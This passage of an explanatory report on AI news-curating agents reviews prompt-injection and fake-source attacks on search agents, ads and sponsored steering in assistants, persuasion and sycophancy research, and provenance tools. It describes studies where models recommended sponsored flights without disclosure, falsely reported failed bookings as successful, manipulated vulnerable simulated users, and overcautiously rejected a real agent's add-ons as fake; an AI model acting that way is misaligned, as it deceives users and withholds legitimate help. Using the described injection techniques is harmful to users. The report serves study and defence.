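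Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot. Users can check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. The profile that Liu and colleagues propose would make this easier by recording where each entry came from.

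### How often models give way

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how 13 models responded to planted search results. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended what the pages promoted.

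| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Misleading search snippet | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| One fake authority | 14.2% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 24.8% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Fake authority and two pages that build on it | 37.2% | 0% | 75.0% |

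Models that almost never followed hidden instructions often accepted false evidence. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one fake source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the search results made little difference.

Even when an attack using a fake authority and its supporting pages failed to win a recommendation, it noticeably shifted the answer towards the promoted product in 15% of cases. In a feed, that might mean a slightly more favourable summary, which would be very hard for a user to spot.

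Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score does not mean that Claude models are immune. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing one of the pages supplied to the model could move a chosen business to the top of a recommended list. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts in each trial and saw the result of each attempt. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, while the same businesses never came top in 160 runs with unedited pages. The successful edits worked 80.5% of the time when replayed in new sessions.

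Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded in 12.5% of Chen's cases, but in 61% of Caville's trials of the full range of techniques. Repeated attempts probably explain some of the difference. Caville's attacker was also promoting a real business that the page already mentioned, which may be easier than promoting an unfamiliar brand. In both studies, claims were more effective than commands. In Caville's trials with visible text, plain claims about the ranking put the business at the top 83% of the time and commands did so 17% of the time, though there were only 12 trials of each.

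Prompt injection works much better on some ranking models than on others. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into irrelevant documents and asked 15 models to rank them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 scored by an ordinary keyword search.

Two models from the Flan-T5 family, which have an encoder-decoder design, resisted injections almost completely. In this design, one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the output. When the two models chose between two or four documents, injections succeeded only about 3% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for models of similar size with the more usual design. The larger Flan-T5 model ranked documents nearly as well as the best model in the study, scoring 0.69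 against 0.75 without attacks. But both Flan-T5 models failed when asked for a whole ranked list at once, so they could not simply replace the model in a curating agent.

### Which models resist better

Studies appear to disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable to injection. Yin and colleagues found that they generally were, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that small models were more vulnerable. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test on compliance documents, injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a success rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 but 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

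A likely explanation is that a more capable model follows all instructions better, including an attacker's, unless its developer has trained it to ignore instructions in fetched text. If so, that training matters more than the model's size, although these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training.

Price may matter more to users. Chen and colleagues tested cheaper and more expensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the cheaper ones did worse in every case. They warn that people using cheaper models could be less safe without knowing it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google has used in its AI search, was steered in 25.8% of cases overall, although the researchers tested it in their own agent, not in Google's product.

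### From the laboratory to a real feed

Most of these rates assume that the planted text reaches the model. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises this assumption, because an edited page may never get through a real system's search and re-ranking stages. The chance that an attack works on a product is roughly:

chance of success = chance that the text reaches the model × chance that it then changes the answer

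If, hypothetically, one planted page in twenty got through, a laboratory rate of 26% would become 1.3%. Yin's conditions especially favoured the attacker because every irrelevant document on the shortlist contained an injection. The researchers call these conditions unrealistic.

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise real web pages that contained injected instructions. The models followed the instructions in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. These injections are probably closer to what an agent encounters on the web today, but most were crude and had nothing to do with promotion.

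*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. Success rates varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

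Competitors knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competitors' success rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-step attack. Even at 0.5% per attempt, someone who can try 200 times would succeed about once on average. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that some newer models resist more than 99% of the known attacks that people wrote for this competition, but that teams of AI agents can still find new ones that work.

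Most of the studies cover products, documents and office tasks. Social feeds may be easier to attack, because anyone's post may enter the pool for an open network's feed, whereas a planted web page has to rank well in a search engine. Google has seen injections on social media but left them out of its scan of the web, to be studied separately. An attack's success would also be harder to measure in a feed, because there is no correct list of the day's most interesting posts to compare the feed with.

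### Defences inside the agent

Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. The available defences lower the risk, but each has drawbacks or gaps.

Developers can try to separate instructions from data by labelling fetched text and keeping information about where it appeared on the page. In Khodayari's test, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to 1.1% when they received the page's full code, which shows whether a passage was hidden, but the longer input also caused 20.3% of runs to fail. A compact, structured snapshot of the page matched the 1.1% rate with only 3.5% of runs failing, which makes it the better option. These methods don't stop a model from treating a false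 claim as true, because they are meant to block instructions and a claim is data.

Filters look for suspicious text and remove it. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for known injection phrases in their main web collection, but only 12,075 were real injections. Many of the others were tutorials and articles about the problem, so a news agent that filtered on these phrases would hide reporting on AI security. It would also miss injections with unfamiliar wording and those in most other languages. Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee safety either, since in six runs a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

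*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a gentler filter, in which a model labels each search result as usable, suspicious or unusable before it writes an answer. The model can use suspicious results if it has nothing better, which should reduce the harm from false alarms. However, text written to steer the answer can also mislead the model when it labels the results.

Chen's fake sources worked because they agreed with each other, so an agent can't rely on comparing several sources to catch false claims. It has to check whether the sources are independent, and signed records of origin might help with this. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a prompt that told agents to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and watch for injections. The prompt reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

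Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. But it was too cautious in a separate test, in which Chen and colleagues asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent. Even with no planted pages, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted fake sources, it recommended an invented add-on every time. An agent as cautious as Claude might leave small or new publications out of a feed.

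Microsoft suggests that users ask an assistant to explain any recommendation that looks suspicious. Any references it gives may help, but the agent's own judgement of its answer is unreliable. After successful attacks on questions about consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that was not told about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

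Restricting what an agent may do limits the damage when other defences fail. A read-only agent cannot send messages or spend money, and an agent whose job is to choose and summarise should lose little from the restriction. InstructAgent's final check for missing or added items is one such restriction, which would stop an injection from deleting a post but not from moving it to the bottom. Likewise, an email assistant without permission to mark messages as read could still leave the deadline out of its summary.

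Limits are more useful for memory. If an agent could save a preference only after the user approved it, the user would at least see a company's request to be remembered. Users would be interrupted more often, though, and those who approve every request without reading it would gain little protection.

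## When the agent serves its operator

Defences against planted text do not protect users from the company that runs the agent. The model has to follow that company's instructions, and the company decides how to train it and what counts as success. The company can steer users on purpose, for instance by favouring businesses that pay, or unintentionally, by rewarding the system for a metric that manipulation happens to increase.

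### The argument against platform agents

Kapoor and colleagues argue that platform agents would inherit the incentives of today's platforms and have far more information about each user. Platforms act as intermediaries between people and what they want, and make money by taking a commission, collecting data or selling attention. A company that uses an agent as the intermediary will want to make money in the same ways.

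Kapoor and colleagues describe the influence of a conventional recommender as "stochastic manipulation". It is effective across a huge population but usually has little effect on any one person, as the very low click rates on targeted advertisements suggest. An agent that has handled someone's email, shopping and reading for years would know them more as a close friend does, and could tailor its influence to them, for example by expressing approval or disapproval of their tastes.

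Relying on an agent would also make this harder to notice or escape. People who compare products or read several news sites themselves can sometimes tell when a platform favours its partners, but they do this less once an agent does it for them. Switching agents also becomes harder, because a new one lacks the knowledge the old one built up over years.

This was a forecast, published before ChatGPT carried advertising, and the paper reports no experiments. Later evidence bears on both the incentives and the value of knowing the user.

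### Advertising in assistants today

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, see them, while Plus and Pro subscribers do not. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. By late August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, gives a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

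Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the main assistants in May, relying mostly on the companies' own descriptions.

| Assistant | Advertising in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sponsored units below answers, for some users |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads above, below and, in some countries, within the answer |
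| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in Copilot's search and answers |
| Meta AI | A shopping mode, and personalised ads across Meta's apps; Meta says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic says that advertisers will not influence its answers |

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are labelled and visually separate from them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements. A language model also suggests candidate advertisements based on the conversation.

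Users have to take this separation on trust. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that people without access to the company's training data and methods cannot check whether the company has tilted ChatGPT's answers towards a product. A label identifies the advertisement below the answer, but it would not reveal a preference the model had learned in training. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained such a preference into ChatGPT.

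OpenAI has already changed some of these arrangements. In February, it said that it matched advertisements to the current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. By the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the choice depended on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. The practice may have changed or may differ between countries. At first, OpenAI also kept advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had begun to accept some health and finance advertisers and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards improved, so it has not broken a promise,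 but users cannot treat the first limits as permanent.

Outsiders can at least study who sees the advertisements. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to do this. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to get advertisements.

### When the operator tells the assistant to sell

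An assistant often recommends only one or two things, in the voice of an adviser. Liu and colleagues expect paid influence to matter more in such recommendations than in a list of search results, and to look less like exposure and more like manipulation. Researchers have tested whether models will favour a paying company and whether people notice.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for an operator that earned commission from certain airlines. The operator's instructions encouraged the models to prioritise those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

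The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). They therefore used what they had inferred about a person to decide how far to favour the company, which some people will find considerate and others will call price discrimination. Many models also failed to say that a recommendation was sponsored, including GPT-5.1 (89% of the time) and Claude Opus 4.5 (98%), so a model that resists recommending sponsored options does not necessarily disclose the sponsorship when it does recommend one.

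Users can defeat this kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) closely reproduced one of Wu's central estimates, then tested requests a customer might type. Asking for a table worked, and the best short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. Asking for a comparison is harder with news than with flights, though, because a reader does not know which stories a digest has left out.

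In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.

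| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

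The accuracy column gives the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

Switching from search to chat made little difference until the researchers told the model to sell. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements out of the answer, as long as the two stay separate. It is less reassuring about the test of "Sponsored Agents" announced in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, in which a ChatGPT user who clicks an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. Users will know who is paying, but so did the participants who saw warnings and labels, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who saw none. The low accuracy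 in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some people saw the labels but did not think of them when asked about the chatbot's bias.

The chatbots sold sponsored books partly by playing down the alternatives. They wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books, and gave the others flat descriptions or added caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats had the strongest statistical links with a sale. An agent that writes a news digest could do the same by writing a lively paragraph about a favoured source's story and a dull sentence about a rival's.

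Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as other participants, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. But more than 60% of every group took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40, so few people can have felt strongly about their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. The study covered a single session, and choices about money, health or politics may be harder to sway.

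In an earlier experiment, reported in *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), this line of research has found that users often fail to recognise such advertisements and sometimes prefer answers that do not disclose them.

### How much does knowing the user help?

In the largest persuasion experiments, personal knowledge about users added little to a model's persuasiveness, although the platform-agent argument relies heavily on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and the choice of prompt by as much as 27%. Giving the model information about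 the person shifted opinions by less than one additional percentage point on average.

The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a particular concern for digests, because readers expect a digest to be full of facts and rarely check them.

A smaller experiment found a larger role for personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi, who later led the book study, and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had no information about its opponent, it was not more persuasive than people by a statistically significant margin. When it had a few facts such as age, education and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness.

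The book study falls between these results. The chatbots tailored their pitch to the reader far more often for sponsored books than for others, and conversations with more tailoring were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. But the study did not control when the chatbots tailored their pitch, so the readers who got more tailoring may already have been easier to persuade, perhaps because they had said more about what they liked.

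Hackenburg's evidence on political argument is the strongest because the sample was large and he assigned personalisation at random. It suggests that knowing someone's age and views does not greatly improve an argument put to them in one conversation. None of these experiments gave a model years of a person's email and reading history, or let it wait until the person was tired or worried, so the comparison with a close friend remains untested. An operator can also use personal knowledge to decide what to show and when, which the persuasion experiments do not measure.

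### Changing what the user wants

A company can also gain by making its users easier to please. Suppose a system can show someone either content A or content B every day. A yields 0.5 units of engagement each day. B yields 0.3 on each of the first two days but 0.9 each day after that, because the person's tastes shift towards it.

| Total engagement after | Content A | Content B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
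| 2 days | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 days | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 days | 5.0 | 7.8 |

A system rewarded for one day's engagement will choose A. Over ten days, B yields (2 × 0.3) + (8 × 0.9) = 7.8 and A yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, so a system rewarded for ten days' engagement will choose B. The totals are equal after three days, and B's is higher from the fourth day on.

The system can learn this without any concept of taste or persuasion. It needs only data in which people who saw B for a while later engaged with it more. The arithmetic is the same whether B is chamber music or conspiracy theories. People often value acquired tastes, so a shift in preferences is not in itself a harm, and what makes an influence wrongful is a philosophical question. But the system selects B because it yields more engagement over time, whether or not the person would have agreed to the change. Judged by the person's tastes on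 the first day, B is worth 0.3 a day, or 3.0 over ten days, and A remains the better choice for as long as the experiment runs.

Micah Carroll, who later worked on CTRL-Rec, developed this idea with three colleagues in 2022 in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argued that designers should estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. Their method trains a model on records of past behaviour to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. It then penalises the recommender if the predicted changes depart from "safe shifts", such as how people's tastes would have developed without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to shift users' preferences, while those with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

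Those users were simulated, and somebody has to decide which shifts are safe. Carroll and other colleagues returned to the second problem in 2024 in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when its actions can change what people want. Each one either left room for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

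Ordinary engagement ranking creates a weaker incentive of this kind, because it scores each post by the user's likely response to that post. However, a company can bring the incentive back through its product tests. If it compares two formulas and keeps whichever produces more engagement, it will choose the one that favours A after a one-day test but the one that favours B after a ten-day test. This happens even though neither formula takes future engagement into account and no employee intended to change users' tastes.

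No public study has shown that a deployed feed learned to change its users' preferences for this reason. The closest field evidence is an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who spent seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The experiment shows that a feed can change what people later choose to see, but not that X's system promoted those accounts because the change would benefit X.

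A curating agent can also shape preferences by talking to its user. People interviewed by Stanford's system often adopted its suggestions word for word. An operator that benefits from certain tastes could have its agent suggest them, then save the user's agreement as a stated preference. Written instructions are supposed to protect people from a system that learns only from their clicks, but these instructions would have come from the agent itself.

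### Training a model to win approval

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, including users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This rewards the model for answers that people like. Flattery or a comforting lie may therefore earn a better rating than the truth, even though a rating is a more considered response than a click.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained fairly small models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. Some models learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. One encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a working week. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving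 properly with everyone else.

The last result matters most for oversight because an average over all users or a test with ordinary questions could easily miss such behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, often failed to detect it. The researchers also tried using another model to remove manipulative answers from the training data. This sometimes helped, but sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation. The experiment was deliberately set up to encourage manipulation, since the researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, and real companies combine user ratings with many other signals.

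A milder version happened in a real product a few months later. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of the positive results, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

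The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (first released in 2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

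A briefing agent trained on the same kind of rating could learn to select stories that make its user feel well informed and in the right. Burton's experiment with a miniature platform found something similar without an agent, as people thought well of the feeds that left them with less accurate beliefs. ChatGPT Pulse used each person's ratings of its cards to choose later ones for them. This is a much weaker form of learning than retraining a model, but it also tends to favour stories that make the user feel informed and right.

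### Competition, subscriptions and reputation

Companies also have reasons not to exploit their users. A rival can offer an agent without ads, and Anthropic has made this a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's campaign before the Super Bowl, which included films titled "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic's choice shows that a major AI company need not rely on advertising as the platforms do. But competition protects people only if they can switch agents without losing too much.

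Subscriptions let a company earn money from the person its agent serves, but the free plan still affects subscribers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, points out that when a company improves its free, ad-supported plan, people will pay less to avoid ads. In the model, some users who see all the ads are better off than they would be if the company relied only on subscriptions, while users on plans with fewer ads or none are worse off. Subscriptions also do nothing about sycophancy. A company that depends on renewals still wants its users to be pleased with the agent, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

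A company that loses its users' trust could also lose the users that advertisers pay to reach. Claire Holubowskyj, an analyst at Enders Analysis quoted in Digiday, says OpenAI has refused to share the contents of chats with advertisers because it cannot risk eroding that trust. OpenAI has also made a commitment that social media companies generally have not: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The blogger Reece (2026) quotes this principle but doubts that a company can make money from advertisements without optimising for more of them.

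The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows how quickly a company may act when users complain in public. The update's flattery was blatant enough for people to share examples of it. But most participants in the book study did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and people cannot punish a company for steering they don't notice. Honest labelling may even hurt a company more than concealment does, at least until somebody exposes it. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which people trusted the AI less when told that a product was an advertisement, because they no longer saw the AI as neutral.

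OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. It did not publish the measures. Trust should hold steady if ChatGPT's answers are as independent as the company says, but it would also hold steady if they were biased and nobody could tell.

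## Provenance: tracing where content and claims came from

Someone who doubts an agent's digest needs a way to check it without relying on the agent. Provenance, a record of where something came from and what has happened to it since, could provide one. The word can refer to the history of a file, such as which camera took a photo and who cropped it, or to the evidence behind a claim, such as the council statement that gave a reporter a number. Files already have a working standard, and governments have begun to require parts of it. But a digest consists mostly of claims, and for those there are little more than proposals.

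### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. C2PA explains how the standard's records, called Content Credentials, stay with a photo from the camera to the reader.

When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it writes a record of when, where and how it did so. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the exact contents of the file, so changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The camera adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

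If an editor then crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software writes and signs a new record, which lists the crop and includes the camera's record and a hash of the cropped image. An app that displays the photo can check whether the image still matches the latest hash, whether the signature is valid, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

The checks on earlier steps are weaker. A cropped photo is usually distributed without the original, so a reader's app cannot recalculate the original's hash. Instead, the editing software checks the original on import and records the result. The record can also have gaps. If somebody crops the photo in software that doesn't record edits and a newspaper then signs it, the newspaper implicitly vouches for an unrecorded change.

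Content Credentials are also easy to remove, because they usually sit in the file alongside the image, and a screenshot copies only the image. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credentials online. An app can find that copy through an invisible watermark in the image, or by matching the image's fingerprint against a database.

### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying better than an attached record, but it holds much less information. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how text watermarking works. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can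 test whether the choices fit it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why longer text is easier to identify. Suppose the key labels each possible next word 0 or 1, and the labels change with the preceding words. At each open choice, the software draws two candidates and keeps one labelled 1 if there is one. Both candidates are labelled 0 only a quarter of the time, so about 75% of the chosen words will be 1s, compared with 50% in text written without the key. Over 20 open choices, the software would average 15 1s, a count that ordinary text would reach by chance about 2% of the time. Over 100 choices, it would average 75, which ordinary text would reach less than once in a million times.

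Factual passages are harder to watermark because the model has fewer wordings to choose from. Light editing probably leaves enough of the watermark to detect, but a complete rewrite removes it.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could mark those drafts as AI text. This is true of translation, since Claude chooses every word. It is less likely with proofreading, because correcting a few commas leaves almost no room for a watermark.

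### What the records can prove

| | Content Credentials | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Who signed the file, which edits they recorded, and whether the file has changed since | That a particular company's model probably chose many of the words |
| What it cannot show | Whether the scene was staged or the caption is true | Whether the text is true, or where its facts came from |
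| What removes it | Screenshots, re-saving, some file conversions | Thorough rewriting |
| What its absence proves | Nothing | Nothing |

A valid signature shows who signed a file, not that its content is true. A government press office could stage a photo, sign it and pass every check. The signature is still useful to a reader who knows the signer's reputation. People also often pass off old photos as today's news, and a signature can expose this if the record with the original date is still attached.

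Even the limited guarantee depends on secure equipment. Wikipedia's article on *Content Credentials* describes a flaw found in Nikon's Z6 III camera in 2025 that let people combine an inauthentic image with an authentic photo and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates.

The standard itself may also have flaws. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the security of C2PA and its implementation. In companion work, which included the first formal analysis of the core protocols, researchers concluded that the current specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals. They consider C2PA promising, but warn that relying on it too early may mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

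### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

None of these tools can show whether a number in a news summary came from a census or a rumour. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes several AI tools for judging what to trust, including one for tracing claims.

In this design, a language model breaks a document into single claims and labels each one as new or taken from elsewhere, and as a matter of fact or opinion. It then follows the citations backwards, from article to report to data, and estimates the likely source where the writer gives none. It also rates each link. Good sources raise the rating, while conflicts of interest, circular citations and groups of authors who cite one another lower it. A public database would store the results for commonly cited sources and let people endorse or dispute individual links. A reader could tap a claim to see either a short verdict or the whole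 tree.

Tracing claims to their sources would help against one attack that Chen and colleagues tested, in which two pages built on a fake authority. A trace would show that all three pages depended on one source with no data behind it. Tracing would help less against three fake sources that each invented their own data, because their chains would look independent. The tool would then have to judge whether the sources themselves were credible.

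Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but errors accumulate along a chain. If a model resolves each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all the links in a four-link chain right only 81% of the time. Covering everything would also be expensive, and the system is hard to start because it makes most sense at a large scale. The design has no accuracy figures yet.

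Forethought also points out that who cited whom is largely objective, while credibility ratings are partly subjective. This seems a good reason to build the citation links before the ratings. A reader who can see that a health claim rests on a press release from the company selling the treatment may not need a rating.

AI answers are easy to trace when the model has written them from pages it fetched, and much harder when it has relied on its training. Forethought suggests giving little trust to AI output without sources, which would encourage companies to make their systems easier to check.

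### One news photo on its way through an agent

An invented example shows what can happen to the two kinds of record. A local newspaper's photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The caption reads: "About 300 households left their homes on Tuesday, the council said." The article links to the council's statement. The newspaper posts the photo on a social network, where a curating agent finds it and includes the story in a morning digest.

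| Stage | Record of the photo | Evidence for the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and picture desk | Survives: the camera signs the photo and the editing software adds the crop | Survives: the caption names the council |
| Newspaper's website | At risk: resizing the photo after signing breaks the match with the hash | Survives: the article links to the statement |
| Social network | Often stripped or hidden | Weaker if the post omits the link or "the council said" |
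| Agent reads the post | Lost if the agent saves only the picture and text | Lost unless the agent saves the passage and its address |
| Digest | Irrelevant to the written summary | Broken if the summary changes the meaning |

Suppose the digest reports that 300 families lost their homes in the flood, when the newspaper's caption said they had left home for a night. Nothing in the photo's record can reveal the mistake. The newspaper could have put its caption inside the signed record, since C2PA allows ordinary photo metadata there. That would protect the caption from tampering, but it would not cover the new sentence that the agent wrote.

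The marks on the agent's output don't help either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a summary can carry a Claude mark even if its ideas and data came from elsewhere. The mark on the flood summary would correctly identify it as AI text, whether or not the summary was accurate. Claude also attaches a credential to supported files that it has made or processed. If an agent converted the photo to another format, an authentic picture could gain a record of AI processing, which an app might wrongly display as "made with AI".

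News organisations are considering how to sign smaller pieces of text. At its autumn 2026 meeting, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, discussed whether people could trace a quotation to its source with cryptographic proof, and how publishers could see what AI agents do with their journalism. Signatures suit quotations because software can check for an exact match. With a paraphrase, somebody has to judge whether it means the same thing as the original. A digest that quoted the caption's main sentence would therefore be easier to check than one that reworded it.

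### What a checkable digest would need

To make its digest checkable, the agent would have to save several things as it worked:

- the original photo with its Content Credentials, and the result of checking them when it fetched the file;
- the address of each page, the time of the visit, and the passage it used, since pages change;
- a link from each sentence in the digest to the passage that supports it, with a note where the agent drew its own conclusion;
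- any common origin of its sources, so that three articles based on one press release do not look like three witnesses;
- a list of the items it considered and left out.

The ordinary software that fetches pages should keep the log of visits, because a planted instruction that misleads the language model could also corrupt a log kept by the model. But ordinary software can't reliably decide which passage supports which sentence, so a model has to match them, and readers need to see the passage to check the match.

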